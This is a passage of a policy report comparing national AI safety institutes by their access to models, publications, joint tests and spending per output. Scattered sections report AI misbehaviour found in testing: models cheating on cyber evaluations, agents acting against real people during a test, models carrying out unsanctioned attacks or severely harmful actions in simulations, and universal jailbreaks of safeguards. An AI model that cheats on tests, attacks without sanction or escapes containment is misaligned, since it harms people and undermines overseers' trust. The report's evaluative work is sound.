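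France and Canada also have domestic developers, Mistral and Cohere. Their institutes could, in principle, get early access to those companies' models without involving the US government. This would do little to help them test the most capable models, however, as long as American companies build them.

### The UK's offer to other countries

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to open the UK institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluations of their models. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree on principles for keeping AI under human control.

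The announcement does not name the countries, set out terms or promise access to models. The UK could hardly grant such access, because its institute has it only with the developers' consent. The most likely help is therefore testing software, training and advice. Sharing results on unreleased models would be more valuable to a country without its own access, but companies would probably have to agree, and after September the American government might object.

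Even this limited offer could affect a comparison of institutes. If a smaller institute runs tests that the UK institute designed, the smaller institute's published work will partly reflect British spending, and the UK institute will spend staff time on work published under another country's name.

### What outsiders can check

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, are the best public evidence of access. They sometimes name outside testers, including the UK institute, which is good evidence that the developer gave those testers access. A missing name is only weak evidence that an institute had no access, because the developer may have left out the test or an agency may have asked for secrecy.

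A card or an institute's own report becomes much more informative if it also gives the following details:

- the dates of the test and of the model's release
- the number of days the evaluators had
- the version they tested, and whether it matched the released one
- whether the safeguards were on or off
- who could approve or block publication of the results

Few public accounts cover all of these. The stated length of access can also be misleading, because evaluators given ten days may be able to use the model only slowly or may lose access for part of that time. Government reports could fill some of the gaps, but the American center reportedly stopped publishing its model assessments in June, so its reports can't help until publication resumes. The American center may therefore have better access than the UK institute but leave less public evidence of it.

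### Access as a variable in a comparison

An institute's access to models partly determines what it can produce. Evaluators who get a model without safeguards three weeks before release can publish findings on release day, which an equally skilled team using the public interface cannot do. Access also depends partly on an institute's earlier work, because companies have more reason to share a model with testers who find real flaws and keep secrets.

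It is hard to adjust fairly for access to AI models when comparing institutes. Comparing only institutes with equal access removes the advantage that a good institute earned by persuading companies to cooperate, while ignoring access gives an institute credit for circumstances it did not create, such as having the main developers in its own country. Security clearance has a similar effect, because an institute inside government can handle classified material more easily than one at a university. The UK institute also has personal links to the security services. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025.

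The events of September 2026 partly separate these influences. The UK institute lost access because of a decision in Washington, not because it had become less competent, and its reputation with the companies could not prevent this. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any UK strategy that relies on the AI institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web. The October reversal is evidence against such a bleak forecast, but it came through lobbying between governments, so it also supports his view that access is now a political matter.

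Access does not always lead to tests either. The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring. The pause overlapped with the American request, so either could have caused a drop in the institute's output that autumn.

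A fairer comparison would start with models that every institute can download, so that differences in results could not come from companies giving some institutes better access. The UK's AI Security Institute reports on its website that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A comparison using only open models would therefore cover abilities that closed models had several months earlier. It would also leave out early testing of closed models, which is much of what the UK institute was set up to do.

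A separate measure of early testing could be the share of major releases that an institute examined beforehand, with the number of days and the state of the safeguards for each. Of the two big releases in early September 2026, the UK institute is known to have tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1. To extend that count to a full year, governments would have to report the models they were denied access to as well as those they tested.

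## What the institutes produce and how to count it

An institute with early access to a model still has to turn that access into something other people can use. Its outputs are the things it produces, not their effects on companies or governments. Most outputs fall into seven kinds, each hard to count for a different reason.

| Kind of output | What it is | Why a simple count misleads |
|---|---|---|
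| Model evaluation | Tests of one or more AI models, with results | One report may cover a single model or a dozen |
| Research paper | A study of risks, safeguards or test methods | A major study and a short technical note both count as one |
| Testing tool | Software or a set of tasks that other testers can use | The release happens once, but people may use the tool for years |
| Guideline or standard | Written advice on good practice | A revised edition can pass for a new document |
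| Grant | Money for outside researchers | Several funders may claim the same project |
| Advice to ministers | Briefings, letters and help with policy | Most of it stays confidential |
| Joint test | An exercise that several institutes run together | Every participant can claim it |

A count also needs a start date, an end date and a list to count from. The British institute's output is the easiest to count because its website has one list of posts that goes back to February 2024.

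### A year of British output

The AI Security Institute published 48 posts from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, up from 30 in the previous twelve months. The later period is also the American financial year, so it works for the US center too. Some posts have no date, but the list runs from newest to oldest, so the dates of neighbouring posts show which period they belong to.

The posts differ greatly in substance. One presents a large study, published in the journal Science, of how AI models persuade people. Another describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for security weaknesses. A third previews all the institute's research for NeurIPS, a big machine-learning conference, so one post covers several papers. At least 12 of the 48 posts are labelled "Organisation". Most of these announce agreements with partners such as Microsoft,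 the voice-software company ElevenLabs and the Australian institute, or report on meetings.

Leaving out those 12 to count only the institute's real work would also exclude two of the year's biggest products, because the institute put the same label on its summary of the first Frontier AI Trends Report and on the first grants from its Alignment Project.

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report, published in December 2025, uses two years of tests to show how fast AI systems are improving. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* gives the main results. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. Many could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from 5% in 2023. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but they went from needing minutes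 to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different forbidden requests. The institute also compared models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology, and tested for early signs of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

A single entry on the list therefore covers much of the testing the institute has done since it opened. Parts of the report were soon out of date. In December the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 it was reporting that the pace was faster and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

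Tools cause the opposite problem. Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, scores nothing in this window because the institute released it to the public in April 2024, although it is probably the institute's most widely used product. The window does include several smaller releases:

- a step-by-step method for using Inspect Scout, which analyses the records that AI agents leave during tests
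- optstop, which ends a test once the results are precise enough, and so saves computing
- ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control
- SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI agents can break out of the closed environments in which testers run them

Counting new releases rewards an institute for launching tools and ignores the work of maintaining the ones that people already use.

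### Counting only evaluations of named models

A stricter rule, counting only posts whose title or summary names a model the institute evaluated, cuts the 48 British posts to six. In the first, from November 2025, the institute tested three of Anthropic's Claude models for signs that they would act against their developer's intentions. Posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in the spring. In July the institute compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed ones, and assessed a third, Kimi K3, together with the American center. In the last post, on 28 September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

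Readers could disagree about whether all six concern "frontier" models. The institute found that the open models trail the best closed ones, so someone who defines "frontier" strictly would count only four.

| Rule | October 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every post | 30 | 48 |
| Posts that name an evaluated model | 2 | 6 |
| The same, closed models only | 2 | 4 |
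| Evaluated models named in the posts | 2 | 9 |

The institute's output grew by 60% under the first counting rule, doubled under the third, and rose four-and-a-half-fold under the last. All four figures come from the same list, and each is a fair measure of something slightly different.

The stricter rule also misses some relevant work. In March 2026 the institute described a test of seven language models on two simulated computer networks, but the post scores zero because the summary does not name the models. A July post on cheating also scores zero. The institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may matter more to other testers than any single evaluation.

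Moving the window changes the total only slightly. The twelve months to 26 October 2026 contain 50 or 51 posts, depending on the date of one entry. They include three posts about the accident with AI agents that made the institute pause its riskiest cyber tests: the original disclosure, an update on security, and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved as it did. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a person rejected the agent's code and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute deserves credit for publishing the three posts, but a raw count would still add three outputs because of a containment failure.

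### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government announced the project's first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at more than £27 million. The researchers can also get access to computing, and mentoring from the institute's scientists. An earlier scheme, for research on the wider effects of AI on society, made 20 awards in April 2025.

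The institute announced its 60 grants in a single post on its website. Counted individually, the grants outnumber everything else it published that year. Either count is valid, but a comparison that counts grants for one country and announcements for another would be useless.

The grants also have several backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Others include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, charities, two British research funders, Canada's CIFAR and the Australian institute. If each public backer reported "60 projects supported", adding up their reports would give a total of several hundred instead of 60. It would be fairer to credit the British institute with running the programme and the other backers with their share of the money.

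Any such count should list company funding separately. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies help pay for a programme that adds to its output. The programme's advisers come mainly from universities and research organisations, and include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. This makes it harder for one donor to steer the results, though the companies still have an interest in them.

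### The American center before and after June 2026

Most of the American center's published assessments are of open Chinese models. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, one day too early for the window used here. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro falls inside the window, and its evaluation of GLM-5.2 probably does too. The center also writes guidance. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guideline on managing the misuse of powerful models. A year later, it published a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks.

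Transformer gives no reason why publication of the center's assessments stopped in June 2026, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the halt independently. The British list contains a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between two entries dated 23 July. The center had worked on that report, and its release about a month after the reported halt suggests that the halt was not complete.

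The halt may have covered only the center's own reports, or officials may have made an exception. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed models on cyber ability, a result the administration had little reason to withhold. Transformer's account is still plausible, since it relied on people familiar with the center, but the center remained publicly visible.

Testing reportedly continued, so a count of American assessments from the second half of 2026 would partly depend on what the institute was allowed to publish. The table compares the two institutes from October 2025 to September 2026 and counts models instead of posts.

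| What counts | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Open models in a published assessment | 3 | At least 2, probably 3 |
| Closed models in the institute's own publications | 6 | None known |
| Closed models, adding results in developers' documents | At least 8 | At least 1 |

The two institutes have similar output on open models and evaluated largely the same ones, even though the UK institute has a far larger budget. On closed models, the UK institute has produced far more. A government that mainly worries about freely available Chinese models could reasonably rate the two equally, but the UK institute is more useful to one that wants independent checks on OpenAI and Anthropic.

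The British list includes no joint evaluations with the American center between their test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and the Kimi K3 report 19 months later. The two had also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024. Both were closed American models tested before release, so Kimi K3 was a much less sensitive subject.

### What the developers' cards credit

The last row of the table depends on the developers' system cards. These can also be used to check Transformer's claim that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit only the UK institute, not the American center, with finding vulnerabilities.

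The claim about credits is correct for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has four sections on work by the UK institute and does not mention the American center. But "vulnerabilities" is a loose description, because only one of the four sections concerns flaws in the model's safeguards. In every round of safeguard testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours.

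The other three sections cover what the model can do and how it behaves. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts. The institute found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research on its own initiative, but the model tried to cheat in 12% of cyber test samples. The institute also found that Sol is easier to monitor when the monitor can read its reasoning than when the monitor sees only its actions or messages to users.

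The evidence for the other card is a little weaker. In the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, four section titles name the UK institute. They cover cyber abilities, the strength of the cyber safeguards, behaviour, and how easily people can monitor the model. No title names the American center, but some are general, such as "Additional external testers", and don't show who did the testing. The card's record of corrections credits CAIS with a contribution to a virology test. CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that could be mistaken for CAISI in a quick search.

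OpenAI credits both institutes in the card for its previous release, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the contrast does not appear there. The American center tested the model for cyber and biological risks, using a version close to the released one and another that refused fewer requests. It found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a benchmark for discovering software flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model themselves. The British results take up more space and include scores and margins of error.

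OpenAI's April card included the American center, but its July card, published after the reported halt, did not. The timing suggests that the halt may have affected developers' documents too. The center might also not have tested GPT-5.6, or OpenAI might have left its work out. The government delayed the model before approving it, so some agency presumably examined it, but the card doesn't indicate this. The cards are good evidence that the UK institute does useful work on unreleased models. They can't support Transformer's broader remark that the institute routinely finds flaws other agencies overlook, because the other agencies' findings may be secret.

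The two OpenAI cards also give different results for GPT-5.5. In April the UK institute reported that the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The July card, which uses GPT-5.5 as a comparison for its successor, gives two in ten. On expert-level hacking tasks, the April scores were 66.7% on a single attempt and 90.5% when success on any of five attempts counted. The July card gives 85.0% without specifying the measure.

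The institute may have rerun the tests with different settings. In April it noted that the model's performance was still improving at the highest computing limits tested, and it has since published a separate study on how such limits affect results. Anyone counting the institute's outputs would have to guess whether the July figures are a new evaluation of GPT-5.5 or a correction of the old one.

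### Findings that stay private

Much of what an institute tells a developer never appears in a list of publications. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.6, it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live results from its filters, none of which a real attacker would have. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

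This is arguably the institute's most useful output, because a company changed its product in response. The only public record of it is one paragraph in another organisation's document, which omits the number of jailbreaks and the details of the fixes. Publishing the details straight away could help attackers. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and research objectives.

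Some private work becomes public later. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that the Cabinet Office confirmed the early test of GPT-6 Astra in September. The institute then published its own post about the model on 28 September. It had no early access to Mythos 5.1, however, so the first results on that model's behaviour came from Anthropic. eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

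An institute could make its private work countable without giving away secrets by publishing yearly figures that leave out names. These could cover the number of models it tested, the number of serious findings it reported and the share that developers had fixed. No institute is known to do this. Without such figures, an institute that privately helped a company close 20 security holes would appear less productive than one that published two short posts.

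### Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France

None of the other five core institutes has a confirmed twelve-month count of its output. Their work can still be described, and it differs in kind from the British institute's.

Japan's institute published its guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming in September 2024, and revised both in March 2025. This output can be counted as two guides, four editions, or eight documents if the Japanese and English versions are counted separately. Two is the sensible figure because a company using the guides needs only the latest edition of each in its own language, but it leaves out the work of revising them.

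Outside researchers do much of the Canadian institute's research, and CIFAR's grants include short projects meant to get new ideas started. The resulting papers appear under university names, often a year or more after the award. Counting only the papers on the institute's own site would miss most of them, and counting grants would credit the institute before the research had produced results.

Singapore's main contribution is to testing methods, much of it through the international network's joint exercises. South Korea's institute and France's INESIA also took part in those exercises. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice in evaluation. Hosting a meeting can be counted as an output, but the British institute's website lists this one as its own post.

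### The network's joint tests

In a joint test, several institutes run the same or similar tests on the same models and compare the results. Differences show how much a result depends on the tester. The network ran three of these exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers, ability in several languages |
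| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity | A mix of open and closed models | AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools |

The first was a pilot in which the three institutes tried working together on one open model. The second has the clearest lessons about differing results. Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

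The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the scoring both varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers used a language model to judge the answers and had people check them. The two did not always agree, so the same model's score could change with the judge as well as with the language. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more careful testing of the automated judge's instructions, and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

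The same nine members ran the third exercise. The AI Security Institute announced it on 17 July 2025 as a way to improve methods for testing agents, and the participants focused more on those methods than on the models' scores. Tests of agents can vary more than tests of chatbots, because the tester also chooses which tools, how many steps and how much computing power the agent may use. The American center took no part in the second or third exercise.

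Counting these joint tests gives another ranking. If every participant gets full credit, Singapore and the UK have three exercises each, Japan, South Korea, Canada and France have two, and the US has one. If only the leaders get credit, Singapore has three, the UK two, the US one and the others none. Singapore is hard to place on any count of publications, but it comes first or joint first on both of these counts. The UK leads on closed models and Singapore on joint tests, so anyone combining them into an overall score would have to decide how much weight to give each.

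### Advice to ministers

The public does not see most advice to governments, but ministers sometimes use it openly. In April 2026 the British government sent an open letter to business leaders about growing cyber risks from AI. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to recent announcements about models that can find weaknesses unusually fast, and cites the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. The institute's evaluation very likely helped prompt the letter, although the head of the National Cyber Security Centre was publicly raising similar concerns at the same time.

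A clearer case is the letter of 29 November 2026 from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to Andy Burnham, which the institute published the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes these passages.

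Burnham read out the central conclusion to a committee of MPs on the day the institute published the letter. He used it to argue for a G20 agreement on AI, which he wants leaders to sign as a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. In WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* he names four guardrails: human control, openness by developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it.

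Few other outputs from the institutes have had as quick and public an effect as the letter. It counts as one post on a list of publications, and it falls two months outside the window used here. It states a judgment about the future, including its uncertainty, and other researchers cannot rerun it as they could a test. Its influence depended on the prime minister trusting the people who wrote it.

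The letter's effect is harder to judge. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. By September he had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table, and a week before the hearing, a cyberattack that he said involved AI tools had disrupted the work and pensions ministry. He was probably moving towards the G20 plan anyway, and the letter gave him an official technical assessment to quote in support.

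## What spending per output can and cannot show

An institute's cost per output is its annual budget divided by the number of outputs it produced that year. This is probably the first benchmark a finance ministry would try. Only the UK institute and the US center have both an annual budget and a year of publications that can be counted, so nobody can yet calculate it for the other five core institutes.

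The British figures are £66 million ($89 million) and 48 posts from October 2025 to September 2026. The American budget is $10 million, or $15 million with half of the federal loan. In the same twelve months, CAISI published assessments of at least four open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model, only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July 2026 (NIST, 2026), so officials can't have stopped all of CAISI's own reports in June.

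The center's publications as a whole are harder to count. In June 2026, NIST's news list for the center had nine entries newer than the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Two of them announce agreements, one with the nonprofit OpenMined and one with the General Services Administration. Adding the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which was missing from the list, and the two July reports gives at least 12 publications.

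| What counts as an output | UK count | UK cost each, US$ million | US count | US cost each on $10 million | US cost each on $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every post or news entry | 48 | 1.9 | 12 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Posts that evaluate a named model | 6 | 14.8 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Evaluated models | 9 | 9.9 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Closed models in the institute's own publications | 6 | 14.8 | None known | No result | No result |
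| Closed models, adding developers' documents | 8 | 11.1 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

The American counts and the British eight are minimums, so the true costs in those rows could be lower.

The American center looks much cheaper per evaluation of a named model, at about a sixth of the British cost based on its $10 million appropriation. For closed models alone, the UK institute is slightly more expensive than the center on that appropriation and clearly cheaper once the loan is included. But the American figure for closed models is based on only one model, GPT-5.5, and a second would halve it.

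### What moves the figure

The counting rule has the largest effect on spending per output. For the same budget and publications, the British figure ranges from $1.9 million to $14.8 million, depending on how outputs are counted. An institute could look more efficient by splitting its reports into shorter posts.

Running tests on a particular model uses very little of the $14.8 million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute made ten attempts per model, so testing an Opus model cost about $850. The main expense is hiring people and building the test. Once the test exists, the institute's cost per evaluation falls in years when companies release many models, even if its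 staff work no better than before.

Accounting for grants lowers the British figure, but the size of the change depends on the method. The AI Security Institute's website mentions more than £15 million in grant funding, without giving a period. If all of that came out of one year's budget, the institute would have had £51 million for its own work, or about $1.4 million per evaluation post. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants instead counts as an output alongside the 48 posts, the institute has 108 outputs at $0.82 million each, almost the same as the American cost per publication. Neither adjustment is quite right, because other donors paid for part of the grants.

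Spending also takes time to produce results. The £66 million covers April 2025 to March 2026, so it overlaps with only half of the output window. If output lags spending by about a year, the right budget is the one for 2024/25, which CSIS put at £50 million, and an evaluation post costs $11.2 million. Matching the months exactly would give a higher figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 review gave the institute £240 million. If that covers three years from April 2026, the budget for the window is about £73 million and the cost per post is $16.3 million. HM Treasury also promised £120 million in October 2026. Spread over three years and added to the £66 million, that would raise the cost per evaluation by 60% before the institute had hired anyone with the new money.

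Some costs fall on other public bodies. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and doesn't make clear who pays for what it uses. Free use of 1% of them would be worth £15 million, spread over the machines' lifetime. On the American side, dividing NIST's whole $55 million for AI research and measurement among the center's four evaluations would give $13.8 million each, close to the British figure. That is certainly too high, but the true cost is probably above $2.5 million, because the center relies on NIST for support. NIST budget slides also put the center's current base at $11.0 million rather than the $10 million used for that estimate.

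The two institutes' costs are also linked. The American center runs many of its tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software. For GLM-5.2, it rebuilt ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, in Inspect, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). British taxpayers paid for Inspect, and using it lowers the American center's cost per output.

### Why seven bodies cannot show a link

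A ministry might instead ask whether institutes with more money produce more. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Statisticians call a correlation significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. For n bodies they calculate

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and compare the result with a standard table. For seven bodies the value in the table is 2.57, so r must exceed about 0.75. Japan and France have no confirmed budget, which leaves five core institutes, and with five the correlation must exceed 0.88. Without Singapore's unofficial figure there are four, and the bar rises to 0.95.

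A single large spender can make the correlation between budget and output statistically significant. Suppose six small institutes have budgets of $5 million to $10 million, in steps of $1 million, and the number of posts falls by one at each step, from ten for the smallest budget to five for the largest. The correlation between budget and posts is then −1. Adding the UK, with its $89 million and 48 posts, changes it to +0.99. That result easily passes the 5% significance test, but only because the UK is far above the others on both measures.

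Using ranks instead of amounts reduces the UK's influence, and the correlation in the same invented data is then −0.25. But seven bodies are still too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.8 among them would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97.

Even a real correlation would not prove that the money caused the output. A government that worries about AI may both fund its institute well and press companies to cooperate with it. Ministers may also raise an institute's budget because it already publishes a lot, which is a plausible explanation for the UK's October increase.

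### Data envelopment analysis

Researchers who compare hospitals or bank branches often use data envelopment analysis, which scores bodies that have several inputs and several outputs when nobody can agree what each output is worth. It works as follows:

1. The analyst lists the bodies, their inputs (budget and staff, for example) and their outputs (evaluations, tools and guidelines).
2. For one body, a computer program searches for the weights that make its weighted outputs, divided by its weighted inputs, as large as possible. No weight may be negative, and no body in the group may score above 1 with the same weights.
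3. The program repeats the search for every other body, so each gets the weights that flatter it most.
4. Bodies that score 1 form the "frontier". A body that scores 0.6 could in theory produce the same outputs with 60% of its inputs if it worked as well as those on the frontier.

The method is attractive because it scores each body with the weights that favor it most, so a body with a poor score can't blame the analyst's choice of weights. When there are few bodies to compare, however, this makes the scores nearly meaningless.

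The UK and the US illustrate the problem when budget is the only input and the two outputs are the numbers of open and closed models tested. The UK has tested three open and at least eight closed models for $89 million, and the US at least four open and one closed for $10 million. The program would put all of the UK's weight on closed models, the output on which the UK is strongest. The UK then scores 0.9 and the US 1, although the US tested about 12 times as many open models per dollar. If the US budget were $15 million, each country would be ahead on one output per dollar, and both would score 1.

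The UK's score of 0.9 also assumes that a body can grow without any change in efficiency. On that assumption, eight American centers would cost $80 million and test eight closed models, so the UK's $89 million looks slightly inefficient. In practice, eight centers might well all test GPT-5.5. A variant of the method drops the assumption, but then the UK scores 1 simply because no other body has tested as many closed models.

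Textbooks therefore give a minimum number of bodies. *Data Variations*, a chapter from a textbook by Cooper, Seiford and Tone, offers this "rough rule of thumb" for n bodies, m inputs and s outputs:

n ≥ max{m × s, 3(m + s)}

A rule for data envelopment analysis sets the minimum number of bodies at inputs times outputs or three times their sum, whichever is larger. With two inputs and three outputs, these are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × (2 + 3) = 15, so the analysis needs at least 15 bodies. There are only seven core institutes, or ten with the EU, Australia and India. The minimum rises with the number of inputs and outputs because each one gives every body another way to score well, while each extra body adds a competitor for the others to match. DEAzone, a website on the method, attributes the rule to a 1989 paper by Banker and colleagues.

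An analysis with one input and one output needs at least six bodies, so seven are enough for that but not for any more inputs or outputs. Such an analysis ranks the bodies by cost per output, so the original problem remains.

The rule is a convention, and many researchers ignore it. Jaafaripooyan, Emamgholipour and Raei reviewed 122 studies of the efficiency of health-care organisations in Iran. Of these, 96 used the method, alone or with others, but only six explicitly applied a rule of this kind. A published ranking of AI safety institutes could therefore look respectable even if it compares far too few of them.

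One common remedy for having too few units is to count each body once for every year, which analysts call window analysis. *Preface to Topics in Data Envelopment Analysis* describes its use on US Air Force data. Seven institutes over two years would make 14 units, one short of the minimum. A third year would bring the total to 21, but the British institute has most of the same staff, tools and agreements in 2026 as in 2025, so counting it again adds much less information than a new institute would. Five of the seven also have no yearly output count.

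### One institute over time

Comparing an institute with its own past avoids exchange rates and most differences in accounting. Britain's AI Security Institute has the longest record. By October 2024 it had published results for four large language models and had run several tests before release. It named two evaluated models on its website in the next twelve months and nine in the year after. Its technical team grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by 2026.

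If the 2024/25 budget was £50 million, spending per evaluation post fell from £25 million that year to £11 million the next. Some of that improvement is probably real, but part of it comes from tools the institute had paid for earlier and from the number of notable models that companies released.

The institute's study of open models is a better template, though it tracks AI models and not the institute. To compare results across years, AISI used only the 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks that it had also given to earlier models. It found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 20 times the computing limit, the open models still matched the same closed ones. A ministry could track its institute in a similar way by choosing a few measures, such as the number of days between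 a model's release and the institute's report, and keeping their definitions fixed for several years.

Fixed definitions can also hide improvements in the tests, so a rising cost per test may mean that the tests are better. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing changes its measured ability, so a thorough test in 2026 needs more computing than one in 2024.

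The American record is harder to compare over time because the center's job changed in 2025. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million, while its published work covered two closed models before release in late 2024 and four open models in 2025/26. Because the subject of the work changed, the difference does not show a gain or loss in productivity.

### Two institutes testing the same model

The fairest comparison between two institutes is on a model that both have tested separately. Several public cases involve the UK and the US, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran independent tests during the same limited period of access and discussed their methods and findings with each other. The US institute measured the model's biological skills with a public set of multiple-choice questions, while the UK institute withheld its biology results. For cyber attacks, the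 US institute used the public Cybench tasks and the UK institute mostly used tasks it had designed itself.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word "joint" in quotation marks and quoted the British description, "separate but complementary tests". A comparison of the two institutes based on their published results would miss the UK's findings in biology. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a second such exercise a month later, on OpenAI's o1, covering three subject areas instead of four.

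Two open models from 2026 make a cleaner comparison, because both institutes had equal access to them.

| Model | UK institute, cyber only | US center |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks (4 months behind) and Opus 4.5 on long attacks (almost 7 months) | Matches Opus 4.6 on cyber (4 months) and GPT-5.2 overall (6 months) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Matches Opus 4.5 on short tasks (5 months behind), but is weaker than Sonnet 4.5 on a long attack (more than 7 months) | Matches GPT-5 across five subjects (about 8 months) |

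The two institutes used largely different tests on GLM-5.2, and both found that its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. The American report came out on 17 July, and the British post, which is undated, almost certainly appeared between 16 and 21 July. The British institute's budget is at least six times the American one's, but these similar findings don't show that the extra money bought nothing. The American report also covered software, science, mathematics and safeguards, and the British budget pays for much more than work on open models.

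The British institute estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about five months behind the frontier, and CAISI (2026) estimates about eight. The British estimate comes from short cyber tasks, while CAISI combined cyber attacks with software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own data put the model only about two months behind. Neither institute is wrong, so a ministry shouldn't rate either one lower because their estimates differ. CAISI published much sooner, though, on 1 May, about eleven weeks before the British institute.

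Small differences between scores deserve even less attention. The American center's report on GLM-5.2 gives the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report on Kimi K3, from the same month and with the same center taking part, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same test. The gap is nearly three times the stated error and may come from different settings or scoring. A difference of two or three points between institutes therefore doesn't show which is the better tester.

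*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) can't serve as a paired comparison of the two institutes, because they published one set of results and nobody outside can separate their contributions. It found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The report is more useful as evidence of how quickly two institutes can work.

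### Minimum thresholds

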